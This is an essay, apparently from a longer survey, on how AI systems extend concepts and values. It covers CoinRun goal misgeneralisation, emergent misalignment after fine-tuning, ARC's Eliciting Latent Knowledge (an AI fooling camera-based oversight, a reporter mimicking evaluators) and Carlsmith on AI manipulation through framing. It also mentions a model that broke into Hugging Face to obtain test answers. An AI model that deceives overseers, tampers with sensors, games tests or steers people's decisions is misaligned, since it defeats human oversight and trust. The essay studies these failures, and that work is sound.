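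It was less successful on photographs of celebrities, where it reached only 55% on the worst group. A rival method reached 81% with extra labels for tuning, but only 41% without them. The problem also arises in medicine. In one collection of chest X-rays, many patients with a collapsed lung already had a thin drain to treat it. A classifier can learn to recognise the drain and then miss patients who have not yet been treated.

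### Smiling faces and the coin again

Aligned AI made the task harder by reducing the number of new pictures that reveal the ambiguity. *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* uses photographs of faces with a word printed on them. In the labelled set, every smiling face has the word "HAPPY" and every unsmiling face has "SAD". The unlabelled set also contains some smiling faces marked "SAD" and unsmiling ones marked "HAPPY". A program has to produce two classifiers from these pictures, one for the expression and one for the word.

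According to Aligned AI, DivDis works best when about half of the unlabelled pictures contain such a conflict. The company's own method scored 0.925 when only 10% did, and averaged 0.903 across shares from 0 to 30%. These scores are less impressive than they look, because mostly random behaviour can score 0.75.

The program also had to be set to look for two classifiers. Armstrong told AXRP that this number is a human judgement about which features matter. Even a picture of two handwritten digits contains hundreds of features, since a classifier could use any curve of either digit. One commenter suggested that a program might sort the unlabelled photographs into four clusters, and that if this failed, two classifiers would probably not be enough for every possible split. Another asked how to stop people from cropping the pictures to separate the face from the word. Aligned AI answered that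 this would be cheating in the test, but accepted that engineers should use such knowledge in a real product. It saw the method as a tool to help engineers monitor a system already in use.

The company then returned to CoinRun with a new agent, which explored 50 levels with misplaced coins, without receiving any reward, and saved what it saw in the first 50 steps of each. An algorithm compared these images with the training levels and produced two candidate reward functions, which corresponded to reaching the end and getting the coin. A "prudent" version of the agent pursued the average of the two. For the other version, a person looked at one typical image for each candidate and chose the coin reward function, which the agent then trained on for another 100,000 steps.

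| Agent | Test levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves right | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| Prudent, pursues both candidates | 65.42% |
| Asks a person to choose | 71.70% |

Unlike the standard agent, the agent that asked went back for coins it had passed. Armstrong and colleagues overstate the result when they call the problem solved, because the agent missed more than a quarter of the coins, though it may have missed some because it died on the way rather than because it had the wrong goal. The algorithm is also proprietary, so outsiders cannot easily check how it produced exactly the two useful candidates.

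Still, the person's answer was much more useful than a label for one picture, because the agent learned from it what its goal was in every level. Designers also don't have to foresee that the coin and wall will separate, though the method does need examples in which they already have, and a person who can recognise the right answer from an image. A system that has to act at once in a new situation has no such examples.

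*Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, by Leask, Armstrong and Gorman, shows how easy it can be for a person to tell which concept a classifier has learned. They recreated an old and probably untrue story about a network that learned to detect the weather instead of tanks. In their version, the tanks appeared on bright days and the empty forests on dark ones. Their algorithm produced a second classifier, and the two pictures on which the classifiers disagreed most made it obvious which one had learned to detect tanks, though it would be harder to draw a picture that distinguishes two ideas of fairness.

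### Language models and moral cases

The CoinRun agent had no representation of a coin, but a language model is trained on text about nearly everything people have a word for. It therefore probably has the relevant concept already, and the difficulty is identifying that concept without being told which one matters. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) tested this with moral cases in *Discerning What Matters*. They first collected responses to 12 short stories from published research, from both six language models and members of the public. Respondents had to list the morally relevant features of each story, weigh them, give reasons, reach a judgement and say what further information would help. Then 590 other people compared the responses in pairs. No model did worse than the public on any of the five tasks, and four models did better at identifying the relevant features.

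The relevant features were much easier to find in the published stories, because their writers had left out irrelevant detail and used words such as "steal". In a second experiment, the researchers wrote 12 new stories that avoided loaded words and buried the relevant facts among irrelevant ones. Three of the six models did worse than the public at finding the relevant features. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worst, and its estimated score implies that people would prefer its answer to the human one about 41% of the time. The human answers were the best of several for each story, which made the comparison harder for the models. Professional philosophers did no better than the public.

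Those models are now old, and Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, tested eight newer ones, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 1,000 generated cases. They asked each model to list the morally relevant features of a case, then asked again after adding irrelevant details, an unrelated story or an old chat. A separate program measured how similar the two lists were in meaning. The average similarity was between 0.80 and 0.86, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for lists about unrelated cases. A much smaller and weaker model often scored no higher than the range for unrelated cases, so the measure can detect failure.

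The irrelevant material often changed how many features a model listed, but apparently not what they were about. The researchers point out that stable answers need not be correct, since a model that gave the same vague list for every case would score perfectly. They also only added material to the cases, so a model can pass this test and still fail to notice that a description leaves out the most important fact.

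Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, are more optimistic. They used a collection of dilemmas for which philosophers had written checklists of what a good answer should consider. Three leading models scored between 68 and 72 out of 100 on these checklists when they discussed the dilemmas freely, but the checklists they wrote themselves covered 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points. In a wider comparison of 11 models, considerations listed only by the models outnumbered those listed only by the philosophers by 2.26 to 1.

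This is good evidence that the models can identify what might matter morally. It is weaker evidence of judgement, because Mistral 7B, a small early model, covered 85.7% of the philosophers' points, more than the far more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro. A long list may include a point just because of its length. Zhu and Lazar also cite an experiment in which irrelevant emotional material shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%, so models may list the right features and still give unstable verdicts.

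Training can make models' moral verdicts more consistent, though someone first has to choose the moral theory. *MoralReason* (2025) reports that models trained to reason as utilitarians, who judge acts by their consequences, or as deontologists, who judge them by duties, applied that approach to scenarios they had not seen.

### When a narrow lesson spreads

Fine-tuning, or further training a finished model on a small set of examples, can also show how a model extends what it has learned. In 2025 researchers found that models fine-tuned on computer code with security flaws went on to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) explains that the effect largely disappears if the training presents the same flawed code as material for a security course. Since the code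 is identical in both cases, the model must be learning something from what the code implies about whoever wrote it.

Like the CoinRun levels, the examples are ambiguous. They fit both "write flawed code" and "be the kind of assistant that harms people", and the model adopts something closer to the second. The paper traces this to a small set of directions in the model's internal activity that existed before the fine-tuning and corresponded to a kind of character. Blocking these directions during training reduced the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to a model without the bad training raised the rate to as much as 45.4%.

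The explanation for this result is still in dispute. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists rival explanations that emphasize either the intent implied by the examples or the training process itself. It warns that measured rates change substantially with the judge or threshold used to score the answers, and that some remedies only hide the problem until a particular context triggers it. Misalignment also spreads unevenly. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning helps to predict which questions it will answer badly afterwards.

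So a model's existing concepts seem to influence how it applies a new lesson to other cases, much as how Edwin had already classified the aeroplane determined which beliefs he gave up. This supports Anthropic's worry that training Claude in a narrow habit might change its character more broadly.

### Armstrong and the plucked chicken

In 2026 Armstrong argued that language models still lack the most important part of concept extrapolation. He says that people in an unfamiliar situation first notice that something does not fit, then work out which concepts are relevant or missing from their first description, and finally weigh these to reach a verdict. He thinks language models are good at the third step but unreliable at the first two, which people perform largely without conscious reasoning.

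Armstrong's illustration comes from an old story about Plato, who supposedly defined man as a featherless biped. Diogenes refuted him by holding up a plucked chicken. Armstrong gave Claude Fable 5 a disguised version in which a scientist defines humans by their upright stature and lack of natural clothing. A listener grabs "one of his fellows" by the neck and says that this one is not a real human because he is small, pale and a bit stupid. Another listener objects that he fits the definition and that excluding him would be wrong. Claude agreed with the objector. It recognised the resemblance to the story of Diogenes and remarked that a plucked bird would have been a better counterexample, but it did not ask whether the small, pale fellow was a bird.

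This is an anecdote about one prompt, and most human readers would probably picture a man too. Armstrong admits that the wording is misleading but says that this is the point, because AI systems will encounter misleading descriptions, some of them deliberate. In his more serious example, someone makes slavery sound like a loving relationship, or a loving relationship sound like slavery, by leaving out the central facts. A model that accepts such a description may reach a terrible conclusion even if it reasons carefully.

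A commenter replied that the test was unfair for a different reason. Diogenes' audience could see the chicken, which gave them far more information than the few words Claude received. The commenter thought that a model with a camera, or a program that describes scenes well, would not make the mistake. Armstrong agreed that this would solve the particular problem, but he expected any such program to fail somewhere else, and cited the continuing need for human oversight of self-driving cars. He also acknowledged that both sides can treat the same history as confirmation, either as steady improvement or as a series of patches that never fix the underlying fault.

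The experiments with moral cases give him only partial support. When Kilov and colleagues asked what further information would help, four of their six models did better than the public on the published stories, but only one did on the new stories. Models can therefore identify missing facts, at least when asked. Nobody asked Claude whether the story left anything out, and models in use will often have to check for missing facts without being prompted. A fair test would remove a decisive fact from many descriptions, give no hint that anything was missing, and compare models with people.

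Armstrong's broader claim, that language models mostly remix what they have read, is hard to maintain now that they have solved mathematical problems open for decades. But mathematics has an external test, since a proof checker rejects faulty proofs. Armstrong's strongest point is that values have no such test. A system may drop a concept such as "human" or "money" from its picture of the world if it can predict better without it, but nobody wants it to drop "human" from its values for that reason.

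One commenter therefore distinguished between generalising abilities and generalising values, and doubted that progress in the first guarantees progress in the second. Another mentioned a model that had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to find the answers to a task in a cybersecurity test. Getting the answer and solving the task usually go together, like the wall and the coin in CoinRun, but the model had become capable enough to get the answer without solving the task.

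Armstrong wants to build systems that extend values as well as people do, and to make this ability part of their goals from the start. He doesn't trust correcting a system whenever it goes wrong, or waiting for more capable models to learn the skill unaided. Even a system that would work out the right values and then follow them must first have that aim. He admits that his approach is risky, because a method for extending values would almost certainly make systems more capable in other ways. He concludes that it is better to develop the method early, while the systems are weaker.

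He has not published the method in detail, so it's too early to judge whether it would work. He expects to be able to test, and to some extent prove, that a system generalises human values at least as well as any human. People would still have to mark the answers, and in a case like the yellow gem they would first have to decide what they had meant.

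## The diamond in the vault and translation between ontologies

People can judge a system's answers only if they can find out what happened. If they can't follow what the system does, they may reward an answer that only looks right. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report published by the AI safety organisation Alignment Research Center (ARC), studies this problem with the example of an AI that guards a diamond.

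The diamond sits in the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery too complicated for a person to operate. The AI that runs it includes a predictor, which takes a camera's current view and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show if the vault carries them out. People judge whether predicted videos look good, and a second model learns to imitate their judgements. The AI then searches for actions whose predicted video the second model would rate as good.

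One sequence of actions might trap a thief behind a steel door. Another might let the thief leave with the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. Both videos show a diamond on its pedestal, so both get the same score. Extra cameras would help only until the search found a plan that fooled all of them. But the predictor could predict the second video correctly only if its calculations somehow took account of the theft and the picture. Christiano and colleagues therefore say it has latent knowledge, and ask how to train it to answer honestly when asked whether the diamond is still there.

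### Two reporters with the same marks

The obvious method is to add a reporter, another part of the network that can access the predictor's calculations and answers questions in ordinary language. Developers can train it on easy cases, in which a weak AI runs the vault so simply that anyone can tell from the video what happened. They then hope the reporter will keep answering honestly in cases too hard for them to check.

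Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The *direct translator* translates the predictor's conclusions into human terms. If the predictor keeps a record of what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond in that record and reports "in the vault" or "in a robber's bag". The *human simulator* uses only the video and the list of actions to predict what a person would believe after seeing them. If the diamond is gone but a picture of it is in front of the camera, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is still there.

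In the easy cases people's beliefs are correct, so both reporters give the same answers and get the same score. If the people labelling these cases make a mistake, the human simulator can score higher by copying it. The coin and the wall in CoinRun posed a similar difficulty, but the designers could separate them by moving the coin. In the vault, people cannot label most of the cases that would distinguish the two reporters.

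People can label a few of them. For example, one person could operate the vault by hand, try to fool the others, and then record what really happened. A reporter that simulated the fooled observers would give wrong answers. But a reporter could instead simulate a more thorough person, who checks for every trick that a human operator might think of. That reporter would pass this training and still miss a trick that relies on physics unknown to people. AI assistants could perhaps teach people the physics, but training a network to acquire such knowledge may take far fewer resources than explaining it to anyone. In that case, the vault's AI would still know more than its overseers.

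ARC rejects a method as soon as somebody describes a possible case in which it fails, however unlikely. Its counterexamples therefore show that a method is not guaranteed to work, but they are not evidence that a real system would become a human simulator.

### A world model without diamonds

So far, part of the predictor's model has been easy to translate as "diamond". But a network trained to predict videos might learn a model of the world that contains none of the familiar variables. A person who inspected it would not know where to look for a diamond, or what "still there" corresponded to. The overseers' question would then lose its meaning, as the agent's own goal does in de Blanc's ontological crisis. Christiano and colleagues think that a change from solid objects to atoms would probably be manageable. They worry more about messy differences, where people might not even recognise the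 system's concepts as concepts.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" requires the reporter to answer honestly only when people already understand the question and the answer would be clear to somebody who knew what was going on. A thief who swaps the diamond for a fake has plainly stolen it. But if somebody replaced its atoms one at a time over many years, it would be unclear whether the diamond was still there, and the paper sets such cases aside.

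This restriction still allows useful questions about unclear cases. Suppose an AI describes the world as constantly changing fields, and a woman asks whether this is the chair she was sitting on a minute ago. If nothing unusual has happened, the AI should say yes, even though its model contains no chairs. If somebody replaced the chair piece by piece during that minute, people may disagree about whether it is the same one. But the AI would be saying something plainly false if it told her that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it. As with Parfit's replica, she can ask what happened without deciding whether it is the same chair.

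Christiano and colleagues think that narrow questions like this might be enough for using powerful AI safely. People could check that they were still safe and had room to become wiser, and leave the harder questions to their future selves. They reason that if it ever became unclear whether people were alive or healthy, something would already have gone wrong. That is a sensible rule for an AI that might replace people with lifelike copies, but it is not true in general. Ventilators, for example, made it unclear whether some patients were alive, but they saved many others. Christiano and colleagues accept that the narrow questions would not reveal subtle manipulation either, and hope to prevent it by other means. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith would also accept an imperfect match between an AI's concept of honesty and ours.

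One reader of the ARC report suggested that the reporter could answer "ambiguous" to everything else, and the AI could then look only for plans that get a clear yes. This would work if the reporter could recognise the ambiguous cases. But even some clear questions may need a follow-up. *Is ELK enough?* considers a plan after which the system observes only a simulation that it will never leave. The predictor could save computation by using its "diamond" variable for the simulated diamond, so a perfect translation would still report that the diamond was there. Somebody would have to think to ask whether the sensors had been tampered with.

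A more basic objection is that the problem may have no solution unless the two ontologies overlap. According to *Core assumptions of ELK*, the thought experiment assumes that "diamond" is a natural category for the predictor as well as for people. Otherwise, there might be no natural difference between a direct translator and a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues admit in a footnote that they cannot specify the translation precisely or say why anyone should expect it to exist.

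### What marking the answers cannot guarantee

Training can still go wrong when an AI and its developers share an ontology. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove this in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, assuming that an agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables. They represent the agent's situation as a causal influence diagram, in which arrows show how variables affect one another, what the agent observes and what its reward depends on. In one example, an AI answers questions about the weather from measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind. Nobody measures sunshine, so the developers cannot directly reward the AI for being right about it.

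An answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the agent's own best guess. In symbols, the answer y to a question about a variable Y is honest if

P(Y = y | o) ≥ P(Y = y′ | o) for every alternative y′,

where o is what the agent has observed and P is the probability according to the agent's own model of the world. A football referee who trusts a linesman with a 99% record can be honest and wrong. However, Friedl and colleagues prove that, in suitable conditions, a capable enough agent with enough information always guesses correctly, so that its honest answers are exactly its truthful ones. This suggests that developers could train an agent to be honest by rewarding true answers.

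Someone or something still has to judge which answers are true. If this evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, then every agent that earns the highest possible training reward is dishonest, because doing so requires repeating those mistakes. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, then reporting the truth and reporting what the evaluator believes earn the same reward in training. For example, an engineer might label thousands of simple programs as correct or faulty without a single error. An agent trained on those labels might learn to find faults, or it might learn to find only the faults that this engineer would notice. The two methods would give different answers for a program whose only fault is too subtle for the engineer to notice.

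The impossibility theorem covers this second situation. It states that a training method that is indifferent between agents that do equally well in training may produce one that simulates the evaluator. The theorem does not show that this will happen, or how often. Friedl and colleagues also define indifference partly by what the developers know, so a method might produce honest agents every time without its developers being able to tell. Their result is close to what the CoinRun experiment had already suggested, and "impossibility" is a strong word for it. But it adds precision by showing that a perfect record in training cannot by itself prove that an agent is honest, even if every mark was correct.

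### Other reasons to favour the honest reporter

The theorem doesn't rule out methods that favour honest agents for a reason other than their marks. Christiano and colleagues had already considered several in 2021, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) then offered prizes for more. Its *ELK prize results* describes one that rewards a reporter for giving varied answers. The table lists four of these methods and how each might still favour a human simulator.

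| Training favours a reporter that... | Why this might favour the direct translator | How the human simulator could still win |
|---|---|---|
| is simple | The simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think | With a very large predictor, the translation may be even more complicated |
| does little computation | The translator can look up what the predictor has already worked out | Working out what people would believe may be quick enough |
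| is consistent across cases | The simulator reports tampering only where people would notice it | It can learn which inconsistencies people check for |
| gives varied answers | More things happen in the vault than people can see on video | It can choose at random among the events that fit the video |

Any of these approaches could still work in practice, because each counterexample requires particular conditions, such as an enormous predictor. In 2021 Christiano estimated perhaps a 50% chance that the worst-case problem could be solved.

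Another approach, suggested by Friedl and colleagues, is to base the feedback on what interpretability methods find inside the network. There is some evidence that these methods can find what a model knows. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* fine-tuned language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in a prompt, then trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The probes usually picked out the right answer even when the model gave a wrong one, especially in the middle layers. This is encouraging, but the models had learned to give wrong answers in response to a single name. The researchers also knew the right answers, and it is harder to tell what a probe has found when nobody can check.

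Another proposal uses the differences between imperfect evaluators. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), a model is trained to respond to evaluators of varying quality, and in use its developers ask it to respond as if to an ideal one. The hope is that the model already has some idea of what a better evaluator would notice. But no ideal evaluator marked its answers in training, so it might respond as if to someone who knows the truth, or only as if to an unusually careful person, and the marks it received may be consistent with either.

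Current models seem to report the beliefs they act on. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) used a large number of a model's responses to infer how likely it took something to be, then compared this with the probability the model gave when asked directly. For the best models, that single answer had over 90% of the inferred belief's predictive power, while weak models did much worse. This is good evidence of consistency, but the test would not expose a thorough human simulator, because all of the simulator's responses could reflect what a person would believe.

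### A variable that every explanation must contain

All of these methods need something in the system's model to correspond to "diamond". *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives conditions under which such a correspondence must exist. Its setup has two agents, Alice and Bob, who observe two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. The agents make the same predictions about these parts but may explain them with quite different latents, or hidden variables. Alice wants to know whether Bob's latent must contain the information in hers.

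Her latent Λ has to meet two conditions. The first is *mediation*, which means that Λ explains all the dependence between the parts. For someone who knows Λ, learning about one part gives no further information about the other:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).

The second is *redundancy*, which means that one can work out Λ from either part alone:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

For example, anyone can tell that a bicycle is green from a small patch of its frame in a photograph, and another patch would do just as well. A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent.

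Temperature is the standard example. In a gas at equilibrium in a closed container, two small regions can be far enough apart not to affect each other directly. Measuring either region gives a very good estimate of the temperature, so temperature is redundant. The molecules move chaotically, so once the temperature is known, their exact positions and speeds in one region reveal almost nothing about those in the other, which means temperature also mediates, at least approximately.

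Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of any latent that Bob could use to explain the dependence between the same two parts. The argument is short when the conditions hold exactly. Bob's latent mediates, so once he knows its value, learning X₁ gives him no more information about X₂. But X₁ and X₂ each determine Alice's latent. If her latent could still have more than one value given his, Bob could learn its value from X₁, and this would give him information about X₂, which must agree with that value. His latent must therefore determine hers. An alien physicist with no word for temperature, but with a complete explanation of why the two regions of gas resemble each other, would have all the information needed to calculate the temperature.

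Conversely, among latents that explain the dependence between the parts, only natural ones are sure to translate. Bob can use X₁ itself as his latent, because someone who already knows X₁ learns nothing more about X₂ by being told X₁ again. He could equally use X₂. To guarantee translation whatever Bob chooses, Alice's latent must therefore be a function of X₁ alone and also a function of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

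The conditions can also hold approximately. Suppose Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two results usually agree. A single fair toss has one bit of uncertainty. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, someone who sees only the second batch has on average 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first result. By the theorem, anyone who knows the coin's bias then has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the first result.

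### When one agent predicts better

Small errors in mediation and redundancy have a limited effect, but the theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make exactly the same predictions about the observed parts. An AI more capable than people will often make different predictions than they do. The vault's AI and its owner may agree about what two thermometers will read but disagree completely about what the camera will show after a complicated plan. Wentworth and Lorell allow the agents to disagree about other things, so the theorem can still apply to the thermometers, but it helps least with the plans that the owner most needs to ask about.

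Two agents' natural latents can also fail to match when their predictions are very close but not identical, as an earlier essay, *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, proves. The essay's example is artificial, and one reader doubted that this would happen with realistic agents trained on somewhat different data. *A robust natural latent over a mixed distribution is natural* offers a partial solution. Suppose an analyst averages several models of share prices, and a latent such as "market conditions" is natural for the average. If it stays natural however she changes the weights, it is approximately natural for each separate model. If one model produced random prices, the latent would fail this test, so the test can reveal that a concept is missing from one of the models.

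Average errors can also hide the cases that matter. In Carol's experiment, nearly all the uncertainty comes from coins that are almost fair, for which the two batches often disagree. Tampering in the vault would have a similar effect. Suppose the camera always shows a diamond and is wrong once in a thousand times. Someone who sees the picture has only about 0.011 bits of uncertainty about whether the diamond is there, much less than in the coin example. By this measure the picture is almost as good as the diamond, even though it is wrong whenever the diamond has been stolen.

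Even where the theorem applies, it shows only that a translation exists. Wentworth and Lorell note that agents still have to work out which words refer to which latents, and a system that contains the right information may not report it.

### Whether consent could qualify

Temperature is a much easier concept than those people need to oversee an AI, such as consent. Wentworth and Lorell do not discuss consent, so applying their conditions to it here is an extension of their work. Consent would not have to explain all the dependence between the parts of a situation. If it were redundant, it would still be a function of any latent that did explain it all, so redundancy is the condition to check.

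Suppose a patient agrees to an operation. The observable parts include her signature, what the surgeon told her beforehand and how she behaved towards her family that morning. None of these alone establishes that she consented. The signature looks the same whether she understood the form or signed because a relative had threatened her, and the surgeon's explanation may have been excellent even if she then refused. Consent seems to require several things, such as understanding, freedom from pressure and an actual decision. Consent fails the redundancy condition when divided up in this way, because we usually cannot tell from one part whether the others were present.

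Using larger parts might work better. If two doctors each interviewed the patient at length on different days, either interview would probably show whether she understood the operation and wanted it. Wentworth and Lorell similarly group 1,000 rolls of a die into two batches of 500, because each batch gives a good estimate of the die's bias. In ordinary hospitals, consent may be close to redundant across the two interviews, and an AI that could explain why they agree would probably have something that translates as "consent".

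However, this depends on the interviews agreeing for the usual reasons. No one arranges the molecules in a gas so that both regions give the same false temperature, but a system that talked to the patient before both interviews could lead her to give the same willing answers in each. Their agreement might then reflect the system's influence. There may also be cases where nothing settles whether she consented, so neither interview could reveal an answer. Redundancy therefore supports using "consent" in familiar conditions more than it supports extending the word to new ones.

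### Whether networks arrive at human concepts

How much these limits matter depends on whether AI systems tend to develop concepts like ours anyway. Wentworth and Lorell think there is ample evidence that they do. Babies learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must have picked out the likely candidates for its meaning before they hear it. Researchers have found a great deal of human-interpretable structure inside neural networks, including apparent representations of human concepts. Engineers can merge parts of separately trained networks with some success, and a 2024 study by Huh and colleagues suggests that different modern networks largely converge on common internal representations.

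The theorem gives a reason to expect this. A natural latent contains the least information needed to explain the dependence between the parts, so a system with limited capacity benefits from storing it. It also contains everything one can learn from each part separately, which is useful to a system that cannot rely on any single observation.

A simpler explanation for much of the convergence may be that networks learn from text and pictures that people made. Hu (2025) points out in *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* that a one-line dictionary entry can teach an English speaker the Chinese word for "horse", but somebody from a place without horses needs a long description. Sharing a concept takes little description when both sides have had similar experiences and already divide them up similarly. A system that learned mainly from its own experiments, or from data that no person could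 interpret, would have less in common with us than today's language models do.

Human concepts also change over time and vary between people. Hu mentions that Greek astronomers had separate names for the morning star and the evening star before they realised that both were Venus, and that Pluto is no longer classed as a planet. Marti and colleagues found that people today hold many versions of a concept as ordinary as "finch". A network could therefore match some people's concepts closely and not others', or match today's concepts and then revise them in ways that people would not.

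In 2021 Christiano and colleagues thought that language models might mostly use human concepts, but also that some of the models' thinking might be quite alien and become more so as they surpassed people. Later evidence favours the first view for today's models, most clearly for physical objects and facts that people can check. It is less reassuring about a concept like "consent", which people use both to predict what will happen and to decide what they may do to one another. A system could share our concept of a diamond but replace "consent" with several variables that predict people's behaviour better.

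## Manipulation when the speaker can predict the reply

A system that predicts people's behaviour well can also predict how its own words will change that behaviour. People have never met a speaker like this. A salesman knows roughly which arguments work, but customers often surprise him. Carlsmith argues in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026) that manipulation is therefore one of the few concepts where the consequences could be permanent if an advanced AI extends it wrongly to new situations.

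Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, thinks most philosophical mistakes do limited damage, but that manipulation is different. People often misjudge whether a remark was dishonest, usually without serious harm. It also takes no subtle philosophy to see that an AI should not kill people or lie about its motives. Doubtful cases often matter less, too. For example, it is hard to decide whether a self-copying pattern on a computer is alive partly because it lacks much of what people value in living things.

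### Why the system may be unable to ask

Carlsmith starts from the view that people, on reflection, mind manipulation so much that systematic manipulation of humanity by AI systems would be an existential catastrophe. By this he means that it would put civilisation permanently on the wrong path. This is plausible partly because manipulation weakens people's ability to correct other mistakes.

We have a poor understanding of which kinds of influence are manipulative. Brainwashing clearly is, but emotional rhetoric is much harder to classify. For example, a charity that shows a photograph of a starving child appeals to the viewer's feelings, but those feelings seem appropriate.

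A capable AI that wanted to avoid manipulating people would have to apply the poorly understood concept of manipulation constantly and in unfamiliar cases. Carlsmith expects such systems to predict and control people's responses far better than parents can with children or advertisers with consumers. Our sense of how much influence is acceptable comes from relationships like these.

The AI could ask people what they would count as manipulation, but Carlsmith gives three reasons why this might not work. First, the case may be too complicated to explain, for example if it involves interacting with a million bots through an intricate data structure. Second, there may be no time to ask. Third, asking may raise the same problem, because the AI can predict how its wording of the question will change the answer.

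Caution would help with the first two reasons. An AI could refuse to use any form of interaction it cannot explain, and it could often wait for an answer, although both would make it less useful. The third reason is harder to avoid because it applies even to simple questions that are not urgent.

Carlsmith concludes that even fairly minimal safety requires AI systems that are able and disposed to extend our concept of manipulation in ways we would endorse. He expects the ability to come with general intelligence, since a superintelligent system would know how people would extend their ethics to a new case. Getting it to act on that knowledge is harder. Developers also cannot leave this task until better AI systems can help, because those systems would already be able to manipulate the people they were helping. They could postpone other difficult questions, such as how to govern the settlement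 of space.

### Every summary changes the answer

A numerical example makes Carlsmith's third reason easier to assess. Suppose a hospital has been trying out an AI system that plans the nurses' shifts, and the manager, Ana, must decide whether to keep it. During the trial, planning took much less time, but the nurses had less say over when they worked. Ana asks the system for a summary of the trial. It could write two summaries with the same true facts, one opening with the time saved and the other with the nurses' loss of say. The system predicts that Ana will keep it with probability 0.9 if she reads the first and 0.2 if she reads the second. If it sends nothing, she will decide from what she already knows, and the probability is 0.4.

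The system has to choose one of these probabilities. Staying silent would withhold facts that Ana asked for, and 0.4 is no more her real opinion than the other two figures are, since it may depend on which nurse last complained to her. Human advisers also affect people's answers, but they rarely know by how much, so they can concentrate on describing the trial fairly. This system can predict the effect of each opening before it sends anything. It could ask Ana how she would like the facts presented, but the wording of that question would influence her too.

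One response is for the system to choose between the two summaries by tossing a fair coin. Ana then says yes with probability 0.55, and the system can't pick the summary that produces the answer it prefers. This matters most when a system advises many people. Among a million managers in Ana's position, about 900,000 would say yes if the system always opened with the time saved, compared with about 550,000 if it tossed a coin for each manager.

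But somebody still has to decide which summaries are in the draw. If the system drafts another summary with a 0.9 chance of a yes and picks among the three at random, the overall probability of a yes rises to 0.67. The system could also change the odds of the draw so that it opens with the time saved in two cases out of seven. The overall probability would then be exactly 0.4, the same as if it had said nothing, but each manager would still receive a summary that strongly affects her answer.

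In *The limits of corrigibility*, Armstrong (2018) accepts that his own techniques for reducing an AI's influence have a similar limit. He writes that, at best, they turn the AI's manipulation of a person into a random walk. Someone who takes 100 steps along a line, each in a random direction, typically ends up about 10 steps from the start instead of 100. Random drift in a person's values is much better than being steered straight to the system's target, but the person still isn't in control of those values.

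Tossing a coin also does nothing to help Ana understand the trial. It might be better to look for a presentation that makes her answer depend less on arbitrary choices. Suppose the system gives both points equal space and suggests that she talk to the nurses herself. Her probability of saying yes might then be 0.55 if the time saved comes first and 0.5 if the point about the nurses does. The system could change the probability by only 0.05 by choosing the order, compared with 0.7 before. It would still influence her, though, and some decisions may have no presentation this stable.

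### Five accounts of manipulation

Philosophers have proposed many accounts of manipulation, mostly with human speakers in mind. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reviews these accounts and cites the philosopher Robert Noggle, who identifies three common kinds, which treat manipulation as pressure, as trickery or as bypassing reason.

Pressure has little to do with Ana's case, since her system does not nag, threaten or offer her anything. Speakers use pressure when they doubt that words alone will work, so an account of manipulation based on pressure will not cover the speakers who are best at predicting replies.

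Trickery involves causing a false belief or some other faulty state of mind, and true statements can do this. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, someone who does not want a friend to board a plane tells the friend about real recent crashes. Under the trickery account, a summary that left Ana thinking the nurses were happy would be manipulative. But suppose the system drafts a hundred summaries, all of which a fair-minded colleague would accept as accurate and balanced, and sends the one most likely to get a yes. Ana then has no false belief about the trial, and at most is wrong about why she received that summary.

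The idea that manipulation bypasses reason comes closer to explaining what seems wrong with the original two summaries. They contain the same facts, so the merits of the case cannot explain the gap between 0.9 and 0.2. Yet Ana read and weighed the facts, and every summary has to put some fact first. If the effect of that order counts as bypassing reason, it is hard to write any summary without manipulating the reader.

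*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) gives a current version of this account, in which manipulation exploits vulnerabilities in how people make judgements, often covertly. Being predictable is not in itself such a vulnerability. A good accountant predictably rejects a sum that doesn't add up because she reasons well. Some influence that offers no new reasons also seems acceptable. Carroll and colleagues mention graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking, which give people no new information but are not clearly manipulative.

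A fourth account, from Daniel Susser and colleagues, emphasises hidden influence. People cannot agree to an influence they don't know about, and may fail to resist it. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably has to be covert. On their view, an influence that someone knows about is persuasion if she accepts it and coercion if she does not. This account sensibly treats the choice among the hundred summaries as manipulation, because Ana does not know how the system made it. It is less clear how much she would need to know for the influence to stop being covert. Most people do not understand how an AI system makes decisions or how its developers trained it, and the developers do not fully understand it either. If this ignorance makes an influence covert, nearly all influence by AI systems is covert.

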